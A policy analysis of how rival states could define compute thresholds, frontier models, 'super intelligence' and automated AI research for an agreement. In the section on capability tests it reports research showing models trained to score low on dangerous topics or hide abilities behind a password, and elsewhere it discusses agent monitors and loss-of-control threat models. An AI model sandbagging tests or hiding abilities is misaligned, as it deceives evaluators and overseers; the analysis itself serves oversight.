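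Synthetic data is training material that AI models produce. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could reduce its compute total by publishing its synthetic data, but its competitors could then use the data too.

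Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, which passes on much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped this clause, along with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. If the larger model's compute counts toward the smaller model's total, a model small enough for a phone may exceed the limit, but leaving it out lets a state spread a powerful model's abilities among models that no agreement covers. The issue is especially delicate between the United States and China because OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. A rule that included the larger model's compute could put a Chinese model over the limit because of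 American training runs.

When one company continues training another's model, it can be unclear whose compute to count. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another uses 8 × 10²⁵ more to train it further. The total, 1.6 × 10²⁶, is over California's threshold. But the law's duties apply to a developer that has itself used more than 10²⁶ FLOP on the model, and read literally, neither company has. Two states could close this gap by counting all the compute used to train a model, whoever supplied it.

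Experiments may be the largest item in a count of training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI spent most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments rather than on the final training of the models it released. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. That wording suits a laboratory where people read the results and decide what to try next. If AI agents run the experiments and apply the findings themselves, the exemption might no longer apply, and the same experiments would have to be counted.

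Now suppose a developer builds one model in the following way, and two states have agreed on a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP without defining what it covers:

| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the first large run | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Synthetic data from other models | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Above |
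| Experiments | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Above |

A government that counts only pre-training would think it had a fifth of its allowance left, while a rival that counts everything would think that government had used more than three times the permitted amount. The Commission's method gives 1.3 × 10²⁵, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ if the synthetic data is public. The two governments could agree on every figure in the second column and still have this dispute, so it could arise without either of them lying, and better monitoring wouldn't settle it.

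### Thresholds proposed for states

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development between states, four of which set a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁵, and separate proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest limit.

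Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce especially dangerous abilities, and they choose a low limit because they think setting it too high could cause human extinction. Their limit is slightly below the compute used to train strong mid-2025 models, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), to leave room for better algorithms.

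The proposals also use their limits differently. Miotti et al. and Aguirre would require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards, so regulators could refuse a worrying project long before it reached 10²⁷. Both also limit processing speed. Under Miotti et al.'s cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, so developers would usually hit the speed limit first. Under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same run would take about 116 days.

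Scher and colleagues also propose monitoring training from 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips can reach in about a week at full speed. They chose this figure so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Negotiators who compared only the headline limits would miss most of these differences.

### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation by improving algorithms and training data, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency improves threefold a year, training a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 3²) for the same ability. At that rate, the thousandfold gap between the proposed limits equals a little over six years of progress.

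A threefold annual gain is close to the central estimate in a 2024 study by Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Across that range, performance that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ two years later. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, which would lower the figure to roughly 6 × 10²⁴. Epoch's study measured how well models predicted text and left out improvements in post-training, so it may understate the gain in the abilities that worry rivals.

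Over time, a fixed compute threshold becomes too high as a measure of danger, but it also becomes too low to identify who is at the frontier. Epoch estimated in 2024 that developers were increasing the compute used to train their leading models four- to fivefold a year. A threshold that covers only the leaders when lawmakers write it soon covers the companies behind them, which California's legislators specifically wanted to avoid burdening.

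The most capable model may not be the one that took the most compute to train. In 2025 Epoch estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, although GPT-5 did better on most tests. OpenAI appears to have gained more by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by pre-training a bigger one. A limit set just below GPT-4.5's total could therefore have blocked that model while allowing the more capable GPT-5. OpenAI has not published the figures, and Epoch expected later models to take more compute again.

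### The case for and against the proxy

The best argument for limiting compute is that states can estimate it before training starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that confidently until the model exists, when it is too late for a ban. They also argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over vague wording, as the history of the word "heavy" in SALT I suggests. The boundary case shows that a numerical limit helps only if the parties also agree on what to count.

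Compute is also only loosely related to danger. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May, and uses it because it considers the alternatives less suitable for now. That defence is reasonable when crossing the threshold triggers paperwork or a closer look, because regulators can correct a mistake, but much weaker when it triggers an attack on a data centre.

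Some of the compute that makes a model powerful is not training compute by anyone's definition. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute, and many models solve harder problems when they run for longer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the size of the pre-training run as only sometimes a proxy for risk, and expect that agreements may later have to deal with post-training or inference. Limits on chips would partly address this problem, because inference also requires chips.

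Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart write that groups of around 5,000 chips might share a run this way, so developers could easily avoid a limit on each building. They propose tracking the chips themselves.

Advances in efficiency are harder to address. States could lower the limit each time, but the agreement would then restrict more and more ordinary work. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. This would slow the advances, but compute would lose much of its appeal as a proxy, since inspectors would have to judge what researchers were studying as well as count chips.

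### Chips as a counterpart to fissile material

Compute limits depend on controlling AI chips, which are in some ways easier to track than plutonium or enriched uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory these processors need. A state couldn't easily build a secret factory for such chips today.

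The chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch counted about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

A rough equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity is the number of chips that could reach a given limit in 90 days. At 35 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The table lists the number of H100s for each limit, found by dividing the limit by this figure, and Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on how easily satellites can spot data centres of roughly that size.

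| Limit (FLOP) | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 370 | Poor, because it looks like an ordinary building |
| 10²⁵ | About 3,700 | Uncertain, and falling sharply with size |
| 10²⁶ | About 37,000 | Good, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10²⁷ | About 370,000 | Good, because a site this large is hard to hide |

Lower limits cover more dangerous work but are much easier to break in secret. A state with a million unaccounted-for chips could do about 270 training runs at once at the 10²⁵ limit. The detection estimates are rough because they rest largely on one analysis of public satellite images. Intelligence agencies may do better.

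A state with fewer chips can reach the same training compute by running them for longer. About 900 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a state could match the 3,700-chip run with about 410 chips.

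## Defining which systems are covered: frontier model and super intelligence

A compute limit applies to a training run, but most agreements would also have to name a class of models, and someone would have to decide which models belong to it. Drafters have defined the class by what went into a model (input), what it can do (capability), and how it compares with the best models of its time (rank). People use "frontier model", the usual English term, for all three.

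### Input, capability and rank

California's law is a clear example of an input definition because its threshold of 10²⁶ operations can be applied without assessing what a model can do.

President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined the models it covered by capability. They were models that exhibit, "or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance at tasks" that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. This included models whose developers had added safeguards to keep users from accessing those abilities. Officials had no agreed way to test for these abilities, so the order set a temporary compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations until they could write tests.

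The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both the United States and China signed, defines frontier models by rank. It covers general-purpose models, and some narrower ones, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The declaration is only a political statement, but it is the closest thing the two governments have to a shared definition of a frontier model. The EU's AI Act also uses rank. A model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Exceeding the Act's compute threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer may contest.

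Chinese regulators have mostly classified systems by use. Their 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments of services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, however capable the model is. The first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) came closer to defining a frontier class. It proposed registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in certain industries, but did not specify the threshold. The second edition graded risk by a system's application, level of intelligence and scale of use.

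The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, focuses on what models can do. It sets red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrolled AI research. It considers a model's abilities together with where the model is deployed and who might misuse it. American companies' safety policies are similar. OpenAI, for example, places a model in its highest cyber category if, among other things, the model could use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Chinese and American experts may therefore agree most easily about capabilities, but neither government has adopted these texts.

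### Hard cases

The table applies each kind of definition to four awkward systems.

| System | Input | Capability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model distilled from a large one | Missed, unless the larger model's compute counts | Covered if it does well on the tests | Usually missed |
| Open-weight model a few months behind the best | Covered if the training run was large enough | Covered if it does well on the tests | Missed |
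| Ordinary model with strong tools | Missed | Covered only if testers supply the tools | Usually missed |
| Model kept for internal use | Covered if the developer reports it or inspectors find the run | Covered only if testers get access | Unclear, because nobody outside can rank it |

DeepSeek illustrated the first case in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train six smaller models adapted from other companies' published ones. DeepSeek reported that the two largest performed about as well as o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier. That final round of training took very little compute, and none of the six was the world's best model, so only a capability test had much chance of covering them.

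Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best of them trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A rolling rank definition, which covers only the models currently ranked highest, would leave out an open-weight model just as it gave everyone, including people no government can inspect, the abilities that had justified restricting the leading models. A rival state worried about terrorists would object to excluding such models.

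Tools can extend what a model can do even when the model itself stays the same. In 2024, researchers at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on real bug reports from open-source software. It solved about 1 percent when given only the relevant files, and about 12 percent when their program, SWE-agent, let it open, edit and test the code. Its training compute was the same in both tests. The phrase "could be easily modified" in Biden's order was meant to cover cases like this, but inspectors could disagree about what counts as easy.

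AI laws often don't cover models that a company uses only internally. The EU's Act applies to models on the market, and its preamble excludes those used for purely internal processes. China's 2023 rules exempt organisations that offer no service to the public. California, however, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Rival states need to cover internal models even more than regulators do, because a laboratory would probably use an unreleased model to automate its own research.

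Civilian AI laws usually leave out military models, however they define the models they cover. The EU exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and California leaves the federal government's lawful activities out of its definition of catastrophic risk. Two rivals could not use either exemption in a shared definition, because the other side's military systems are a large part of what each fears. Military systems can also be small. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's published Llama models, with 13 billion parameters, to handle military intelligence. Meta had probably trained it with around a hundredth of the computing power set by the EU's threshold.

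### Leaders and followers

Defining covered models by their rank can also exempt the follower's models, however capable they become. Suppose two states agree to restrict any model that matches or exceeds the best in the world, and they can score models on a common scale. In the first year, the leader's best model scores 100 and the follower's scores 90. In the second year, they score 130 and 120. If a model that scored 100 was dangerous enough to restrict in the first year, one that scores 120 is too, but the agreement covers only the leader's models in both years.

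If an agreement covered only the most capable model, the leading state would have no reason to sign. The trailing state might sign gladly, then want new terms once it caught up. The trailing state's developers would also have a reason to stay just behind, or to appear to. And if the trailing state secretly had a better model, the leading state's model could be covered by mistake.

The phrase "today's most advanced models" in the Bletchley Declaration can be read in two ways. If "today" means November 2023, when the declaration was signed, the threshold is fixed at about the level of GPT-4, and many ordinary commercial products now exceed it. If "today" means whenever the declaration is read, only the few most advanced models at that time count. The signatories did not need to choose between these readings because the declaration imposes no restrictions.

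Negotiators could instead rank each country's models separately and cover, for example, the three most capable on each side. That would spread the burden evenly, as the equal ceilings of SALT II did, but it would restrict harmless models in the weaker state and require each side to disclose every model it had. A fixed threshold of compute or ability avoids these problems. The leading state would still reach the threshold first, but the same rule would apply to the other state once its models reached it.

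### What capability tests give away

Capability is closest to what rivals care about, so it would be the natural basis for a definition if tests of it did not become outdated so quickly. When researchers published GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in November 2023, GPT-4 answered 39 percent correctly and human experts 65 percent. Ten months later, OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 78 percent on a selected part of the set, compared with about 70 percent for experts. A treaty covering systems that matched experts on GPQA would have covered none when the test appeared and, before long, every serious developer's main product. Harder tests would postpone the problem, but the two states would have to agree on each new one.

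A state under a limit would want its models to score low, whereas commercial developers want high scores. Researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while doing well on everything else, or to hide an ability until a user types a password. An inspector who sees a low score can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or has been trained to hide it, especially if the developer controls the machine that runs the test.

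The remaining problem is secrecy. A test that established whether a model could break into well-defended networks would also show the inspecting state how good its rival's cyber weapons were, and perhaps which flaws they exploit. The questions can be sensitive too. The American agency responsible for nuclear warheads has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024, but it could hardly give its questions to Chinese inspectors, who could infer from good questions some of what a bomb designer needs to know.

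Inspectors would reveal much less if they reported only whether a model passed. But a rival would still learn from a pass that the other state had crossed a line the rival cares about, and under MAIM that might provoke sabotage. States therefore have a reason to prefer tests that are too crude to reveal much, even though such tests define the covered systems poorly.

### AGI and superintelligence as names for a class

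Some proposals name the feared system, usually AGI or superintelligence, instead of using a measurement. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes AGI as human-level and superintelligence as superhuman, both above today's single-task AI. These definitions are based on capability but include no test for it.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more specific than most definitions, but it leaves unclear how much work counts as "most", and whether a system must actually be doing the work or only be capable of it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and in 2025 they agreed that independent experts would have to verify any such claim. The two companies were business partners and could take disputes to court, which rival states generally can't.

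Another obstacle is that the technical path to AGI is uncertain, as Lu Chuanying stresses in the report by Xiao and colleagues. Lu cites the dispute between the researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether large models can lead to AGI. A government that shared LeCun's doubts could sign a ban on developing AGI, keep training larger models, and say in good faith that it was complying.

### The naming episode of September 2026

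In September 2026, President Trump renamed the whole field of AI "super intelligence". He thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's poor standing with the American public. There is no sign that anyone considered how the phrase would work in an agreement between rivals, and it was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*.

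President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House issued a fact sheet, which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued its own list of results the next day, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
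|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement on the name | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies" | None mentioned |
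| Definition of the term | None | None |

The rows on the talks and the channel are otherwise almost word for word the same, so officials had evidently settled a common text and then disagreed on one term. Trump wrote afterwards that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied this. A foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In Chinese, the spokesperson called the term the American side's *tifa*, or official formulation, a polite way of attributing it to the United States without adopting it. Gerard Smith's delegation was in a similar position in 1972, when it announced a meaning for "heavy missile" that the Soviet side had not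 accepted. This time the White House went further by announcing that the other side had agreed.

### What the two names cover

On 29 September, four days after the fact sheet, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The new term keeps the old one's legal meaning, which is broad enough to cover a spam filter. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* defines it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

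The Chinese ministry did not define "AI" in its list, but China's 2022 national standard on AI terms describes an AI system as an engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. If each government meant its ordinary domestic definition, "SI" and "AI" cover nearly the same very broad class of systems, and the disagreement over the name is harmless.

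It is far from certain that they did. The order's definition applies only within the order, and the White House had spoken earlier of "applicable emerging technologies", which suggests something narrower than all software that makes predictions, though it did not say which technologies were applicable. Anyone who knows the older sense of superintelligence could read the American text more narrowly still, as an arrangement about machines that may not exist yet. Chinese readers are especially prone to this mistake, because *chaoji zhineng* is both the standard translation of the older term and the phrase Chinese officials and newspapers use for Trump's term.

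The US executive branch now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, so an American warning about a "secret super intelligence project" could refer to a military translation program or to the project that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. The new usage also causes confusion in American politics. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to ban artificial superintelligence permanently, which in the executive branch's vocabulary would mean banning AI.

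The American meaning may also change. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new federal definition and to advise whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing one. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that only Congress can change the statute, and that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public. If Congress narrowed the term to the most capable models, fewer events would count as "SI incidents" for the United States, while "AI incidents" would stay as broad for China, without either government breaking its commitments.

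Even if the two domestic definitions matched perfectly, they would not settle which systems an agreement covers. Both separate AI from other software, but a limit or a warning has to separate dangerous AI from other AI. American officials already need a second term for that. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed on the same day as the order has "Super Intelligence" in its title and "Frontier Responsibilities" in its subtitle, and according to Arnold & Porter its commitments concern frontier models. With either term, the two states would again have to choose whether to identify the covered systems by compute, test results or rank.

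The two governments could take up that choice in their new dialogue. But Michael Kratsios, the American science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. He might well see a definition that bound both states as a step in that direction. Trump has also made terminology a matter of loyalty, and in October he called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY". That leaves his negotiators little room to accept China's wording in a joint text.

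States can agree on what a treaty covers even if they use different names for it. SALT II listed both the Soviet and American names for each missile, which worked because both sides could identify the same missiles in the same silos. The two governments would first have to agree on which systems "super intelligence" and "AI" cover, using a list of models, a compute threshold or a test that both accepted.

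## Defining automated AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. The term adapts an older one, recursive self-improvement, which suggests a single program editing itself, but they mean a large population of AI systems that together design the next generation. They write that even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

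Six months later Hendrycks and Khoja described the same activity as one in which AI systems have broad licence to design their successors and human oversight is "minimal". A laboratory where three people loosely supervise 100,000 agents meets the second description but not the first. The proposal's lead author has therefore defined the activity in two slightly different ways, and no government has accepted either definition.

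### From assistance to autonomy

Epoch AI has proposed a scale for work between AI assistance and full autonomy. Its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) borrows its method from O*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. The paper lists more than sixty tasks that people at a leading AI company do, such as watching a training run for faults or choosing which experiment to try next, and rates how far current AI automates each one.

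| Rating | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps occasionally, for instance with looking things up |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
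| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

An intelligence recursion corresponds roughly to a rating of 5 on every task that matters, but nobody knows which tasks those are. Epoch AI points out that some tasks may disappear, since AI systems may not need to write each other memos, for example. Future systems might also do research in ways that don't resemble human work, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out the important part of that research. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective.

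### What the developers measure

The figure people now quote most often comes from Anthropic, which used this scale and says that its AI model, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means level 4, at which a person still supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5.

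Anthropic's own models did the rating. The company acknowledges the risk in this and the lack of any standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An average across all research also doesn't show which parts AI leads. A laboratory could reach 90 percent with people still choosing every experiment or with AI choosing most of them, and a rival would worry much more about the second case.

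OpenAI used Epoch's list of tasks differently, to sort the text its coding agents produce by the kind of work involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that use of the agents grew in every category between January and August, though high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. The company also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An "intern" is therefore somewhere around level 3 or 4, and the two companies' figures can't be compared directly.

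The other common measures are easier to collect and harder to interpret:

| Measure | Recent figure | Who measured it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code, May 2026 | Anthropic | Who decided what to build, and who checked it |
| Share of research led by AI | 26 percent at Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models | Which tasks AI leads |
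| Length of task done without help | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | METR | Work with no clear test of success |
| Amount of agent work | About 30,000 agents at once at Anthropic; 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work at OpenAI, August 2026 | Each company | Whether the work was useful |
| Human checks | About 50 high-priority cases a week sent to people at Anthropic | Anthropic | How carefully anyone looked |
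| Speed of progress | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR | How the work was divided between people and AI |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a figure of 16 hours, which is the task length at which the model succeeds about half the time. That is near the top of what METR's tasks can measure.

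The share of code is the weakest of these measures, because programming is only part of research. If programming takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.64 of the original time, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would run only about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

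Measures based on engineering also leave out the quality of the research. If agents write all the code for a study and run every experiment, but experts reject its conclusions, a measure that counts only the engineering would still rate the project as almost fully automated.

### The test of twofold acceleration

A company can also define the line by the speed of progress, whoever does the work. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more compute or other inputs.

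According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

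METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. It put Anthropic's October progress on tasks with clearly defined results at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has.

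This disagreement is partly about how to count AI's contribution. Suppose a company's progress is exactly twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. The company has crossed the line if the test is whether progress has doubled with AI as the main cause, but not if the test is whether AI alone has doubled the rate, because AI alone raises it to only 1.8 times the original. The result also depends on the baseline. METR warns that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, so comparing against a faster earlier period would give a smaller multiple.

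Even inside Anthropic, evidence for the cause of the acceleration is hard to find. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because individuals working faster does not mean the company speeds up by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before fully automating it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, by the American think tank IFP, likewise finds good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation but much less understanding of how much automation would speed up AI development.

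### How scientists and institutions word the line

In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing based their red line on whether a human had given permission. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. Field and colleagues quote a shortened version of the statement. The full version requires human assistance as well as approval. It also counts building a new system of similar or greater ability as a form of self-improvement, which matters because AI companies mostly improve their models by training new ones. But requiring assistance may make the statement stricter than the signatories intended, since it would forbid a fully automated project that a person had knowingly authorized.

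American developers' policies set thresholds based on both the research work AI can do and how much it speeds up progress. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI reaches the highest threshold for self-improvement if it can act as a research agent that outperforms human scientists, or if it produces a major model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress and another for AI that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. A laboratory that tripled its speed would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's speed threshold.

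Chinese institutions tend to define the danger as a loss of control. The framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI describes the risk as "uncontrolled" autonomous AI research. When the laboratory tested current models in July 2025, it reported that none had reached even the yellow line, the early warning for this risk. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 describes a system that gathers resources and copies itself, but gives no measure of how much research AI does. A government that defines the danger this way could accept a fully automated laboratory if its operators could stop it. Under the MAIM proposal, that laboratory would still be unacceptable, because a recursion that stayed under its owner's control would threaten everyone else.

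### Four test cases

**Agents write all the code and people choose the goals.** This is not an intelligence recursion, because people still direct the research. It clearly meets the broad definition in Field and colleagues' interviews, and AI would lead or complete most of the tasks on Epoch's list. But choosing goals can mean picking each experiment or telling the agents once a year to build a better model. In the second case, the research is effectively automated. Drafters would have to specify which decisions people must make, such as which changes go into the next training run.

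**People approve every step without reading it.** This formally satisfies the Beijing statement's demand for approval. Anthropic's systems examined more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. Checking each one for five seconds would have taken about 1.4 million hours, or the full-time work of some 8,700 people for a month. The company instead uses automatic monitors, which blocked about one decision in 47,000. Commercial tools are also moving toward automatic approval. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic changed its coding assistant in August so that, by default, a program approves most actions that users used to approve themselves. An inspector would therefore learn more from how long approvers take and how often they refuse than from the number of approvals.

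Definitions of automated AI research may not cover AI that improves chips rather than models. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not count this, since the system was not designing the next generation of AI. Yet faster chips let a developer train a larger model in the same time. Anthropic's test excludes acceleration from added compute, but it is unclear whether that exclusion applies when AI is the reason for the added compute. States worried about the speed of AI progress would want to include chip design, but an agreement that did so would also cover much of the semiconductor industry.

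**A laboratory automates its research for one week.** By the MAIM authors' definition this is a recursion from the first day. Suppose research goes ten times faster that week and at its usual rate for the rest of the year. The laboratory does 61 weeks' work in 52, which is only 1.17 times its usual pace, so a test based on a year's average would miss the episode. Tests that require sustained progress have the same gap by design. They avoid false alarms from a lucky month, but a rival might care about that one week above all. (Whether rivals would have time to respond is a separate dispute.)

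### What a rival could see

Rival states watch data centres because they are large and use a great deal of power, but size and power use show very little about whether people or AI systems do the research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR as saying it was "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster improvement. A foreign analyst who tracked only Anthropic's chips and electricity would have had no reason to suspect that its models were improving nearly twice as fast.

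In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then an unreleased model, after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Its records show that in the following week, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning and related work on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent. Computing power for the same kind of work on other models rose by 17.2 percent, enough to replace about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that the total for this kind of work fell by only about 2 percent. A rival measuring electricity use could hardly have noticed that the most sensitive work had been cut by more than half.

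The same signs can also cause false alarms. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and begin sabotage, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. As an example of missed progress, he cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which owed much to better algorithms and surprised American policymakers in January 2025 although they had been watching Chinese AI for years.

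Staff numbers are an unreliable measure of automation, because a laboratory that no longer needs its researchers could either dismiss them or keep them. At OpenAI, agents' total working time was below that of the human staff until June 2026 and three times as high by mid-August, and the change did not require the company to employ fewer people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the ratio of a company's research spending on equipment to its spending on people. An outsider could estimate this roughly from payrolls and chip purchases, but the ratio also rises when chips become more expensive or a company trains a larger model.

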